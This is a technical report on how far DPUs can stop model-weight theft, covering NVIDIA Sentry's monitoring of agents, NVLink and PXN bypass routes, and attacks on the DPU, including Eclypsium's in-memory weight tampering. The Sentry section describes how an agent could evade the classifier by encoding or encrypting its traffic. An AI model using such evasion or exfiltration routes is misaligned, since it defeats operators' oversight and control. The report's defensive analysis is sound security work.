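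Files are sometimes easier to recognise than tensors in transit. Some checkpoint formats begin with a list of the tensors' names and shapes, which a DPU could find if the file crossed the network unencrypted. That would catch someone who copied the file carelessly, but an attacker could easily evade detection by removing the list or sending it separately.

### What sizes and timing reveal

The DPU can often guess the purpose of honest traffic without reading the payload. Each kind of data on the RDMA network tends to move in its own way:

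- **Gradients** move in regular bursts, once per training step, between the same servers and in similar amounts each time.
- **Caches built from prompts** go from the servers that process prompts to the servers that generate answers. Their size depends on the prompt.
- **Checkpoints** go to storage at long intervals, and each is at least as large as the model.
- **Weights** for a new deployment come from storage and reach many servers at about the same time.

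The sizes can be quite informative. For each token of a prompt, a typical language model stores two sets of numbers in every layer. In a model with 80 layers, where each set has 8 groups of 128 numbers stored at 16 bits, the cache takes up:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

A transfer of 655 MB therefore suggests a prompt of about 2,000 tokens, provided that the second server doesn't already have part of it. Even if IPsec encrypts the traffic, someone tapping the cable could estimate the length of users' prompts.

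These patterns are much less reliable against an attacker. Someone who controls both ends of a connection can cut a model into 655 MB pieces and send them when real caches would move. Padding every transfer to the same size would also hide the patterns, although it wastes bandwidth. Sizes and timing are therefore more useful for spotting faults and unplanned changes than for proving that a server is not sending weights.

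### NVIDIA Sentry

Content inspection is far more practical for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a system that monitors the requests these agents send to a model. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, where the agent can't alter it. A companion post (NVIDIA, 2026) places Sentry in a larger design called OpenShell, whose software keeps each agent in a sandbox and uses a separate process to check the agent's outgoing requests. Sentry repeats some of these controls in hardware outside the host.

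The part of Sentry that handles the traffic is DOCA Tower, a proxy based on Envoy. It is transparent, meaning that the agent's software addresses the model directly and needs no proxy settings. The summary at the top of NVIDIA's post, which is AI-generated, adds that Tower terminates TLS and uses Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine for evaluating access rules. Together with the way TLS proxies normally work, this gives the following path for a request:

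1. An agent on a server with Vera processors opens a TLS connection to the model.
2. The BlueField-4 directs the connection to Tower.
3. Tower presents a certificate in the model's name. If the agent's software accepts it, the two set up an encrypted connection that ends at the DPU.
4. Tower decrypts the request and checks it against the operator's rules. These can take account of information from Argus, such as whether the agent's container matches an approved version.
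5. Specialised AI models can classify the conversation, either before Tower passes it on or in parallel, to detect an agent that has drifted from its intended behaviour.
6. If the rules allow the request, Tower sends it to the model over a second TLS connection. The reply returns by the same route, so Tower can inspect that too.
7. If the agent breaks a rule, the BlueField-4 can cut it off in hardware.

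Each step is easier for text than for tensors. A thousand users generate only a few megabits of text a second, far less than a single BlueField-3 core carried in Tetrate's test. Requests to a model also usually come as structured text with named fields for the instructions, the conversation and any tools the agent tries to use, so a rule can refer to a particular tool.

This design first requires that the agent have no other route to a model. NVIDIA's architecture puts the BlueField-4 on the server's only network path. If an administrator later adds a network card, or someone runs a small model on the same server, the agent could use a model without sending anything through Tower. The operator therefore needs to check the server's wiring and software as well as the proxy's rules.

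The agent's software must also accept Tower's certificate. An administrator normally arranges this by adding the operator's certificate authority to the software's trusted list. Some programs accept only one specific certificate and would still refuse to connect. An agent that gained root could remove the operator's authority from the list, but the DPU would still intercept the traffic, so the agent would only break its own connection.

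Inspection also works here because the model has to understand the request, so the agent can't simply encrypt the text with a secret key. It could use a simple code that the model can decode, such as an unusual way of writing letters, and a classifier might miss this. If the agent is communicating with an outside server that the attacker controls, it could use strong encryption inside the TLS connection, and Tower would get only unreadable data. The operator's best defence in that case is to block unknown destinations.

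All the published performance figures come from NVIDIA. It claims that the system can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation, and that its security software on BlueField-4 enforces network and file access rules at up to 800 Gb/s and detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only tools that use no agent on the host. The 800 Gb/s figure equals the speed of the card's network port and applies to access rules, which the embedded switch can apply to headers. It doesn't measure how fast Tower decrypts and classifies requests.

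Accurate detection also matters more than fast quarantine. If the BlueField-4 takes 10 milliseconds to cut off an agent, the agent can send at most 1 GB at the port's full speed, and far less if it is sending text. If the classifier never flags the agent, the response time makes no difference. To judge Sentry, an operator would need to know how often it misses a harmful request and how often it blocks a harmless one.

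### Why the proxy does not work for RDMA

Sentry cannot protect GPU-to-GPU traffic in the same way, partly because that traffic goes through the ConnectX-9 cards and not the BlueField-4. Tower would have nothing to inspect unless the operator rerouted the data.

RDMA also has no step like the one where Tower presents a certificate. When a program encrypts a tensor on the GPU, the two ends can agree on a key in advance, so a device between them has no chance to take part. If the tensor is unencrypted, there is no TLS connection to terminate, and the DPU can read only unlabeled numbers.

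A proxy for RDMA is still possible in principle. It would have to accept a write into its own memory, examine the data, and issue a second write to the real destination. Inavolu and Hasan's DPU already does something similar on the sending side, with its stand-in queue pair and extra buffer. But the proxy would have to hold each block while it decided, and GPUs waiting for gradients would sit idle. That delay may be acceptable for occasional transfers to storage, where an operator could inspect a checkpoint before it leaves the cluster.

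## Why NVLink traffic never reaches the DPU

A DPU can filter, count or inspect only data that passes through a network card. NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, bypasses the network card. In the newest racks, NVLink is several times faster than the network and connects GPUs in different hosts.

### From one GPU's memory to another's

Suppose a GPU in server A writes a block of data to a GPU in server B, and both servers are compute trays in the same GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA documents how the two hosts set up shared memory, and *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the rack's wiring. Together they give this sequence:

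1. A program on B allocates some GPU memory and gets a handle for it. B's GPU driver maps the memory to a fabric address, which other GPUs on the NVLink network can use.
2. B's program sends the handle to a program on A.
3. A's program asks its own GPU driver to import the memory. A service called IMEX, which runs on both hosts, fetches the mapping from B, and A's driver adds it to the GPU's page tables.
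4. A's GPU writes to the mapped address, much as it would write to its own memory.
5. The GPU's memory system finds that the address belongs to another GPU and turns the write into NVLink packets.
6. The packets leave the GPU on NVLink wires. Each GPU has 18 NVLink ports, one for each of the rack's 18 NVSwitch chips.
7. The NVSwitch forwards the packets to B's GPU according to its forwarding table.
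8. B's GPU stores the data in its memory.

The first three steps happen once, and the program can then repeat the other five as often as it likes. Almost every part of the RDMA route is missing from them:

| RDMA over the network | NVLink |
|---|---|
| Queue pair, descriptor and doorbell | A write to a mapped address |
| rkey | An entry in the GPU's page tables |
| PCIe bus | NVLink wires that start at the GPU |
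| Network card and embedded switch | None |
| IP or InfiniBand addresses | Fabric addresses |
| Ethernet or InfiniBand switch | NVSwitch |

When one GPU copies data to another over NVLink, the packets never enter a network card. Flow rules on the DPU therefore cannot match them, and no DPU setting can block, slow or log the copy itself.

The DPU may have some influence over how shared memory is set up between hosts. NVIDIA says IMEX sends its mapping information over TCP/IP on the data or management Ethernet network. If that traffic goes through a port the DPU controls, the DPU can log which trays are setting up shared memory or block them from doing so. Blocking is a blunt control because NVLink jobs that span several hosts fail without IMEX. An attacker with root on both hosts might also find another way to pass the mapping.

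### NVLink between hosts

In an ordinary eight-GPU server, all the GPUs connected by NVLink belong to one host. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a cluster of such servers with B300 GPUs, where any group of more than eight GPUs must communicate partly over the network. If a DPU controlled every network card in that cluster, it could police all the GPU traffic between hosts.

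An NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, and each tray normally runs its own operating system. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, all 72 GPUs can communicate over NVLink by default, so each GPU can reach 68 GPUs on other hosts.

A DPU can thus inspect much less of the same job's traffic on a newer system. A model split across 64 GPUs needs eight of the B300 servers, and data moving between them crosses their network cards. In an NVL72, the job fits inside one rack, and all of that data can stay on NVLink. An operator who changed systems would see the east-west counters fall even though the GPUs exchanged as much data as before.

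NVLink also gives an intruder a possible route from one host to another. NVIDIA describes access control on every export and import of GPU memory through IMEX, but it also explains that IMEX runs in each tray's host operating system. An attacker with root on host A therefore controls A's copy of IMEX. Host B's protection then depends on its own software and on any limits the operator has set at the NVSwitches.

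### The share of a GPU's bandwidth that a DPU can police

For Vera Rubin, the current generation, NVIDIA lists 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth per GPU. Both figures add the two directions together, so the bandwidth in one direction is half:

NVLink: 3 TB/s ÷ 2 = 1,500 GB/s

Network: 0.45 TB/s ÷ 2 = 225 GB/s

NVLink is therefore 6.7 times as fast as the network. If the DPU controls all the network cards, the share of the GPU's external bandwidth that it can police is:

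225 ÷ (1,500 + 225) = 13%

Older accounts give a slightly lower share because they use figures that NVIDIA has since revised. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported at the end of October that NVIDIA had reduced the NVLink figure for Rubin from the 3.6 TB/s it originally announced. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* adds that the network figure for the whole rack rose from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s. That increase of 3.6 TB/s exactly matches the combined bandwidth, counting both directions, of 18 BlueField-4 ports at 800 Gb/s, so NVIDIA probably started counting the DPUs' own ports rather than making the other cards faster.

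The 13% also assumes that Astra, which lets a BlueField-4 configure the east-west cards, is active. Without it, the DPU controls only its own ports, which four GPUs share. The table gives one-way bandwidth per GPU. The GB300 row uses the NVLink and ConnectX-8 speeds in StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026). The tray's BlueField-3 has two 400 Gb/s ports but can carry only about 480 Gb/s (60 GB/s) across both, or 15 GB/s for each of the four GPUs.

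| System | NVLink | East-west card | GPU's share of the DPU's ports | What the DPU can police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 15 GB/s | 1.5% |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 without Astra | 1,500 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 25 GB/s | 1.4% |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 with Astra | 1,500 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 25 GB/s | 13% |

These are shares of capacity. The share of actual traffic depends on the job and could be close to zero for a job that fits inside one rack. The calculation also leaves out the link between each GPU and its host processor. Counting that link as external would reduce the 13% to about 10%.

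### Leaving through another host

Every tray in the rack has its own network cards, so data can enter NVLink on one host and leave the rack from another. The low percentage would matter less if data sent over NVLink had to stay inside the rack, because that data would not have been stolen.

Suppose the DPU in tray A blocks all connections to the internet, while the DPU in tray B allows them because B answers users' requests. An attacker on A copies a 1 TB model over NVLink to the GPUs in B. At the full speed of one Rubin GPU, this takes:

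1,000 GB ÷ 1,500 GB/s = 0.67 seconds

B's four GPUs have 288 GB of memory each, or 1,152 GB in total, so they could hold the whole model if they were otherwise empty. If they were busy, the attacker could send the model through a small buffer instead. A program on B then sends the data out through B's DPU, which records it as ordinary outbound traffic from B. A's DPU has no record of the transfer.

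The attacker needs to run code on both hosts. This is a weak obstacle if the attacker has taken over a job that spans the rack, because such a job normally has processes on every tray it uses.

Outbound policy therefore has to cover every host in the NVLink domain, meaning the hosts whose GPUs can reach each other over NVLink. If 17 trays in a rack have strict rules and the 18th has its BlueField in NIC mode, all 72 GPUs can send traffic out through that tray without DPU enforcement. An exception for one tray, such as permission to upload files to an outside service, is also available to the other 17.

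An operator who wants different rules for different servers should put them in separate NVLink domains. Separating a server that only prepares data or uploads results is easy, but separation is harder for a model that answers users, because the servers that hold its weights also need a route to the outside.

### PXN and the source of a transfer

Ordinary software also sends data out through another GPU's network card. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, has done this since version 2.12 in 2022 using a feature called PXN (short for "PCI × NVLink").

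PXN suits clusters that connect the first network card of every server to one switch, the second card to another switch, and so on. Each such group of cards is a rail. NVIDIA gives the example of a message from GPU 0 in one server to GPU 3 in another. Without PXN, the message leaves through card 0 and has to cross three switches to change rails. With PXN, it takes a shorter route:

1. GPU 0 writes the data over NVLink into a buffer on GPU 3 in its own server.
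2. GPU 0 notifies the host thread that manages card 3.
3. Card 3 sends the data through a single switch to card 3 in the other server, which delivers it to GPU 3 there.

A network log would show a transfer from card 3, although the data came from GPU 0. PXN can also combine up to eight messages into one, and all GPUs in a server share their connections to a given destination. A single queue pair may therefore carry data from eight GPUs. A filter such as JANUS, which can match the destination queue pair, cannot allow one GPU's data and block another's on that connection.

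PXN is still on by default, according to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*, and NCCL always uses it for send and receive operations, even if the GPU has a suitable card of its own. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.28.3* turned on a variant for Grace Blackwell systems that also lets data pass through the host processor on its way to another GPU's card. *NCCL Release 2.31.2*, from 2026, fixes two faults in PXN, one of which affected racks with NVLink between hosts.

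NVIDIA describes PXN as a relay between GPUs in the same node, so the card normally still belongs to the sending GPU's host. This is less certain in an NVL72. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.27.5* fixed an error in which NCCL, while using PXN, tried to share ordinary host memory between nodes, which suggests that the library had at least attempted to relay data through another tray. An operator can check for such relaying by sending data from one GPU and reading the counters of every card in the rack.

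Some newer software makes traffic even harder to attribute to individual GPUs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text goes to a few specialised sub-networks, or experts, on different GPUs. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel* describes a library that sends this data across the network to a GPU on the same rail, which then passes it over NVLink to the GPU that needs it. The receiving card, too, may therefore belong to a different GPU from the one that uses the data. On the way back, the GPUs in a node first add their results together and send only the partial sum, so network records can't be used to separate each GPU's contribution.

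Even the people who run a cluster may not know which network card a transfer used. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports one network card close to each GPU. It bases this on the configuration rather than on counters for each transfer, so it treats which card a given transfer actually used as a separate question.

Relaying also makes blocking a suspicious GPU's network card a less effective response to an incident. *R2CC* (2025) describes a system that keeps training running when a card fails by moving its traffic to healthy cards. One of its methods, PXN, relays the data through another GPU and needs a buffer of only some tens of megabytes there. Such software might treat a blocked card as a failed one and route around it.

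An operator can turn PXN off with an environment variable, but on an untrusted host the tenant controls that variable, and an attacker could write a relay that doesn't use NCCL. It is safer to write rules that treat all the GPUs in an NVLink domain as a single source.

### PCIe, local disks and other network cards

Data sent between GPUs can also bypass the DPU when it doesn't use NVLink. NCCL can copy data directly between two GPUs over PCIe, for example when they share a PCIe switch. The DPU is also attached to PCIe, but it receives only the requests addressed to it, so these transfers don't reach it.

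The host also influences the routes these transfers take. On Grace Blackwell systems, NVIDIA has administrators set PCIe access controls through the host kernel's boot parameters. These controls determine, for instance, whether a request from one device to another must first go up towards the processor. A bare-metal tenant with root could change the parameters and restart the server.

Copies from a GPU to host memory also bypass the DPU. *FlexLink* (2025) points out that in a Hopper-generation H800 server, a GPU's traffic to the network card and its traffic to the host processor share one 128 GB/s PCIe link. If the DPU blocked the card, the GPU could use the whole link to fill host memory.

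From there, or directly from the GPU, data can go to a local disk. NVIDIA's listing of a GB300 tray shows an NVMe drive next to each GPU and its network card. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested a B300 server with a 7.6 TB drive, enough for seven copies of a 1 TB model.

To get a copy on a local disk out of the building, the attacker needs either a network connection, which a DPU may control, or someone who can remove the drive. But the attacker can leave the copy there until an operator loosens the outbound rules, or until the server passes to another tenant if nobody erases the drive. An operator can prevent this by replacing local drives with DOCA SNAP's network disks.

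The last path is any network card that the DPU does not control. In most Hopper and Blackwell servers, this includes all the east-west cards. It would also include any adapter added later, so operators should periodically check the server's hardware against its inventory.

### Controls at the NVSwitch

Since NVLink traffic between hosts has to cross an NVSwitch, the switch is the natural place to control it. In an NVL72, the switches are in their own trays and run their management software on a separate operating system, so the tenants' hosts don't control them. NVIDIA describes management functions for setting up routes, monitoring errors and performance, and exporting telemetry.

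Counters can measure how much data crosses the NVLink ports. They could help an investigator confirm a relay if a burst on tray A's NVLink ports coincided with unusual outbound traffic from tray B. They would make a poor alarm, because a busy Rubin GPU can send 1 TB in under a second of normal work.

**Partitions** divide the GPUs into groups that cannot reach each other over NVLink. An NVL72 starts with one partition for the whole rack, and an administrator can create smaller ones. On an eight-GPU B300 server, Yin and Wang found 15 possible partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs, and each took 10 to 20 seconds to activate. They ran two tenants at once on separate pairs of GPUs, and each tenant could see only its own pair.

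Partitions are the most useful of these controls for outbound policy because with smaller partitions, fewer hosts need the same rules. But like InfiniBand partition keys, they determine only which endpoints can communicate, not which operations or memory addresses those endpoints can use.

Partitions may not stop every leak either. *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrated covert channels over NVLink, in which one program signals to another by causing small delays or changes in performance counters. It also found leakage between two virtual machines. The experiments used older generations of NVLink without an NVSwitch, so they are weak evidence about an NVL72. Such a channel would probably be far too slow to carry a large model.

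Encryption protects data on the NVLink wires. Yin and Wang copied data between two B300 GPUs at 510 GB/s with encryption on, inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the server's operator cannot access. They did not measure the same copy without encryption, so any slowdown is unknown. Encryption helps a tenant who distrusts the operator, but it gives the operator no control over what the tenant sends. The tenant cannot verify the routing tables in the NVSwitch or the software that wrote them.

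None of the three provides rules for individual packets like those on a DPU. The NVSwitch hardware does process the contents of some packets, using built-in engines that add up numbers from several GPUs as the data passes through. Searching the data for a stolen model would be a different function, which only NVIDIA could add to the chip. Even then, if a GPU in a GB300 rack spread a copy of the model evenly over its 18 ports, each NVSwitch chip would receive only one eighteenth of it.

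NVIDIA's current plans for the DPU do not cover NVLink. According to ServeTheHome's report on NVIDIA's August 2026 Hot Chips talk, the company presented NVLink as a way to make several GPUs inside a tenant operate as one system, and applied its DPU controls to the other networks. This design makes sense for separating tenants, since a tenant's GPUs do not need protection from each other. It offers much less to an operator who wants to stop a compromised job from moving a model between its own hosts.

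## Attacks on the DPU itself

A DPU's filters, limits and logs are only as reliable as the DPU. An attacker who takes it over can remove the rules, falsify the counters and, in some configurations, read and change the host's memory.

### What an operator has to trust

Security engineers call the parts of a system that can break its security the trusted computing base. For a BlueField, it includes more than the card:

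| Part | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|
| NIC firmware | Ignore the rules in the embedded switch or miscount traffic |
| Boot chain | Start altered software every time the card restarts |
| Arm operating system | Replace the rules and stop the logs |
| Services in containers | Misuse whatever access the service has, such as Argus's access to host memory |
| Management controller (BMC) | Reinstall the card's software or unlock it for the host |
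| Out-of-band network | Reach the BMCs and read or change unencrypted management traffic |
| Policy controller | Send permissive rules to every DPU at once |
| Administrators | Any of the above, with valid credentials |

Other companies' software can add to this list, because a flaw in it can become a flaw in the DPU. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (Kfoury, Choueiri and colleagues, 2024) describes firewall functions from Palo Alto Networks and a virtual router from Juniper that run on SmartNICs.

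A dishonest administrator can compromise a DPU without exploiting a flaw. NVIDIA's *Adding New Machines to an Existing Site* covers how to reset a DPU's BMC password, replace its firmware and disable secure boot, all normal maintenance tasks. Administrators can also leave a card exposed by accident. According to NVIDIA's *DPU Mode Installation*, a new BlueField treats the host as trusted until someone closes the host's RShim access near the end of the installation.

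### From the host over PCIe

The host is the most important starting point for attacks on a DPU, because the DPU is supposed to withstand an attacker with root access to the host. Public records identify each flaw by a CVE number and usually score its severity from 0 to 10 on the CVSS scale.

| Flaw | Who could exploit it | Severity | Affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65094 | A user of a virtual machine | 9.0 | BlueField-3's Virtio-Net | NVIDIA's update of 28 July 2026 |
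| CVE-2025-23351 | A user with a virtual function | 9.0 | ConnectX and BlueField | Check NVIDIA's bulletin for the card |
| CVE-2025-23299 | A privileged local user | Low, by one rating | ConnectX, BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 | Firmware 46.3048 for ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 |
| CVE-2025-23256 | A local attacker | High | BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 | Firmware 45.1020, or 35.4554, 39.5050 or 43.3608 on older release lines |

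Virtio-Net lets a BlueField present a standard virtual network card to a virtual machine. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* says a flaw in Virtio-Net lets an attacker write chosen data to unintended places in memory and then run code. Rankiteo's *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* adds that a low-privileged user of a virtual machine could exploit it without anyone else's help. Virtio-Net's control software runs on the Arm cores, so a successful attacker would probably be running code on the side of the card that holds the operator's rules. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists versions before 1.7.21, 24.10.50, 25.10.2 and 25.10.6, on different release lines, as affected by the July bulletin.

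CVE-2025-23351 is more worrying for a locked card. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the flaw is in the command interface and could let an attacker run code on the device. A host's driver needs that interface to create queue pairs and register memory, so zero-trust mode can't simply close it. The flaw also affects ConnectX cards, which carry the east-west traffic in most Hopper and Blackwell servers.

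Severity ratings can mislead an operator who doesn't trust the host. Cybersecurity Help's *Privilege escalation in NVIDIA Bluefield and ConnectX* (2025) rates CVE-2025-23299 as low severity even though it can lead to code execution, presumably because the attacker must already have high privileges on the server. A bare-metal tenant has those privileges, so the flaw is serious when the DPU is meant to enforce restrictions on that tenant.

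Server makers don't always supply the fix. Dell's *Security Update for NVIDIA Bluefield and ConnectX Vulnerabilities* (2026) provides new firmware for ConnectX cards but refers owners of BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 cards to NVIDIA. Dell's *Security Update for NVIDIA Bluefield, ConnectX and DOCA Vulnerabilities* (2026), first published in late February, about five months after NVIDIA's bulletin, does the same for CVE-2025-23256. heise's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* called CVE-2025-23256 the most dangerous flaw in NVIDIA's bulletin and reported no attacks at the time.

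Staying on a long-term release is not enough to keep a DPU patched. NVIDIA's *LTS Releases* lists version 32.47.2682 as the February 2026 long-term firmware for BlueField-3. This version should include the fix for CVE-2025-23256, but it predates the July 2026 bulletin.

Argus may create another route from the host to the DPU, because an attacker with root on the host controls the data structures Argus reads. A bug in how Argus parses them could let the attacker affect the DPU without using the network interface. This is a general risk of memory introspection, and there is no public case involving Argus.

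### From the network

An attacker elsewhere on the network can send packets to a DPU but usually can't issue commands to it. The exposed parts are the packet-parsing code in the firmware and virtual switch, and any service that accepts connections on the DPU's network addresses.

In 2023, a flaw was found in Open vSwitch, which NVIDIA uses on the DPU's Arm cores. One unusual packet could make the switch install a rule that mishandled other traffic. The flaw, CVE-2023-1668, was rated high severity, and the Open vSwitch project fixed it that year. Such a flaw is more dangerous on a DPU than on an ordinary server because the embedded switch would apply the faulty rule to later packets at full speed.

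An attacker with no existing access cannot exploit any of the four flaws in the table from the data network. This is mildly reassuring, but bulletins cover only flaws that someone has found and reported.

### From the management side

The BMC can reinstall the DPU's software, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the BMC can bypass everything on the Arm cores. In 2024, TZCERT, Tanzania's computer emergency team, relayed an NVIDIA notice about a flaw in the BMCs of BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 that could let an attacker take control of the system.

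NVIDIA builds the BlueField BMC on OpenBMC, an open-source project. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's implementation of IPMI, an older management protocol. The flaws let attackers bypass the login or raise their privileges. Operators should check whether their BlueField BMC version includes the affected code, and turn IPMI off if they don't need it.

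TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that scans found 86,000 management controllers (BMCs) exposed to the internet. That figure covers servers in general, but the shared BMC password in NVIDIA's DPF deployments would make an exposed controller more dangerous.

### From one service to another

The operator's services on a DPU normally run as containers that share one Linux kernel. A container restricts what a program can reach, but a flaw in the kernel or in a privileged service can let the program escape that restriction. An intruder who entered through the telemetry service might then change JANUS's rules or use Argus's access to the host.

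AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists two such flaws, CVE-2025-23257 and CVE-2025-23258, in two "collectx" packages of DOCA's telemetry software. Versions 2.9.3 and 3.0.0 fix both flaws, and version 2.5.4 also fixes CVE-2025-23258. heise reports that most of the flaws in the same bulletin let attackers raise their privileges, so these two probably do too.

Some SmartNICs separate programs even less. *SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC* (Zhou, Wilkening, Mickens and Yu, 2024) demonstrated attacks on commercial cards in which one network function (a program such as a firewall or address translator) read or changed another's data. A function could also slow others by overloading a shared bus. The card's management system had full access to every function.

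Their proposed hardware, S-NIC, gives each function its own share of the card:

- Each region of memory and each line of cache has one owner, and the hardware refuses access to everyone else, including the management system.
- Each function gets its own virtual accelerators for jobs such as encryption.
- Each function gets a fixed share of the bus, so a busy neighbour can't slow it down or learn about its activity from delays.

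S-NIC's designers estimated that it would add roughly a tenth to the chip's area and power consumption, with little loss of throughput. It also makes the chip less flexible, since a busy function can't borrow memory or bus time that an idle one has reserved. Only a chip manufacturer could build S-NIC, and the results come from simulation.

S-NIC would help most where tenants run their own functions on a provider's card. On the DPUs discussed here, the operator owns all the services, so hiding them from the management system matters less. S-NIC's hardware separation would still stop an attacker who compromised the telemetry service from reaching the filter.

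### Physical access

Someone with physical access to the rack can bypass the DPU by plugging a cable into a different network card. Taking over the DPU is harder, but physical access allows attacks that software can't prevent. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one such attack on host processors. An attacker who controls the server fits a small device called an interposer between a memory module and its socket. The interposer replays old encrypted data, which the processor accepts as current.

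DDRop doesn't transfer directly to a BlueField-3, whose memory is soldered to the card, but it shows that encryption doesn't always protect memory from someone with physical access. The practical defences are locked racks and alarms for unplugged cables, which cost little compared with the servers.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

On 29 October 2026, the hardware security company Eclypsium published an attack in which a compromised DPU or BMC changes an AI model's answers. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the research as joint work with NVIDIA, whose computing platform the researchers used. Lyngaas (2026) reported the results for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

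*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker must already have access to the DPU or the BMC, and certain protections must be off. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

The researchers altered the model's weights while it was running. In one test, the model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and in another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人* (何, 2026) reports that the attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes another risk from Eclypsium's report, that a small change could bias a code-writing model towards insecure code.

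The usual checks, such as verifying a model file's signature before loading it, miss this because the attacker changes the copy in memory afterwards. Eclypsium, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls the difference an "integrity gap". Network logs don't help either, since no weights leave the server. An endpoint agent could recheck the weights in memory, but an attacker who can rewrite the host's memory could rewrite the agent too.

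The speed is plausible. A BlueField-3 can use a 16-lane PCIe Gen5 link, which carries about 63 GB a second in each direction, so reading 1 TB of host memory would take:

1,000 GB ÷ 63 GB/s = 16 seconds

An attacker who knows where to look would need to read much less. A DPU that can change the host kernel's code can also make the host change the weights in GPU memory.

The demonstration is good evidence of how much damage a compromised DPU can do, but we can infer little from it about how easily someone could compromise one. *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a talk by Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael, provides some of the missing evidence. They bypassed UEFI secure boot on a BlueField-3 and built what they call the first known DPU bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system and can survive a restart. They then attacked the host from the DPU by direct memory access (DMA),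 in which a device reads or writes memory without the processor's involvement.

NVIDIA replied that the industry already knows about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. That is probably right for a well-configured server. The main such protection is the IOMMU, but Argus requires a bare-metal host to turn it off or set it to passthrough. Setting up a bare-metal host for Argus may therefore remove the protection that would contain a compromised DPU.

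Confidential virtual machines offer another defence. They treat devices as untrusted, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains, so the restriction that keeps Argus out of their private memory should also keep out a hijacked DPU. An operator who wants this protection has to give up using the DPU to inspect that memory.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a platform that checks the firmware and hardware of AI servers. It also belongs to NVIDIA's programme for start-ups. However, Kalaycı reports that two independent hardware experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible. NVIDIA's participation also makes it unlikely that the basic result is wrong.

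### Secure boot, step by step

Secure boot prevents a card from starting software that lacks a valid signature. On a BlueField, NVIDIA anchors the process in code and fuses inside the chip, which nobody can rewrite:

1. The chip's read-only code loads a public key from storage outside the chip. It computes a hash of the key and compares it with one that the manufacturer burned into the fuses.
2. If the hashes match, the code uses the key to check the signature on the first piece of boot software.
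3. Each piece checks the next before starting it. NVIDIA signs this software.
4. The last of these pieces, the UEFI firmware, checks the operating system's boot loader and key system files against certificates stored on the card. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* explains that code with a bad signature, or none, does not run.

The boot chain normally ends with the operating system, so it doesn't check the operator's flow rules, and containers need their own signatures. Lyakhov and Michael's attack broke the UEFI stage, so all the checks before that stage could have passed.

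An administrator can also disable UEFI secure boot, sometimes by accident. NVIDIA lists as a known issue that deleting the public key while Redfish is enabled turns secure boot off. The operator should therefore check the setting after every maintenance job.

### Attestation and its limits

Secure boot blocks unsigned software but doesn't show which signed version is running. With attestation, the card sends another machine a signed report of which version it is running. *Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that BlueField uses two standards for this, DICE and SPDM.

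DICE ties the card's keys to its software. The chip starts with a secret that never leaves it. Before each boot stage runs, the previous stage measures it, which means computing a hash of its code, and derives a new secret:

*s*ᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ, H(codeᵢ₊₁))

HMAC is a version of the hash function H that also takes a secret key. Changing a single byte of the code changes the next secret and any keys derived from it, so the altered software can't sign as the original.

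SPDM carries the report. A typical exchange works like this:

1. The operator's verifier, which should run on a separate machine, sends the card a random number.
2. The card returns its certificates, its measurements and a signature that covers both the measurements and the random number.
3. The verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturer. It also checks the random number, so an attacker can't reuse an old report.
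4. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of approved versions.
5. If everything matches, the operator lets the card and its host join the cluster.

Armada uses a similar order, in which its software validates the firmware, system image and network configuration before admitting the host.

A valid report proves that a genuine card measured approved software when it started. Several kinds of attack are compatible with that:

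- The approved firmware may contain a flaw. A card with the CVE-2025-23351 bug would pass until the operator removed that version from the list.
- An attacker may have changed the software in memory after the card started, as Eclypsium did with the model.
- The rules may be wrong. A card with perfect firmware can still let all traffic through or leave the host unlocked.
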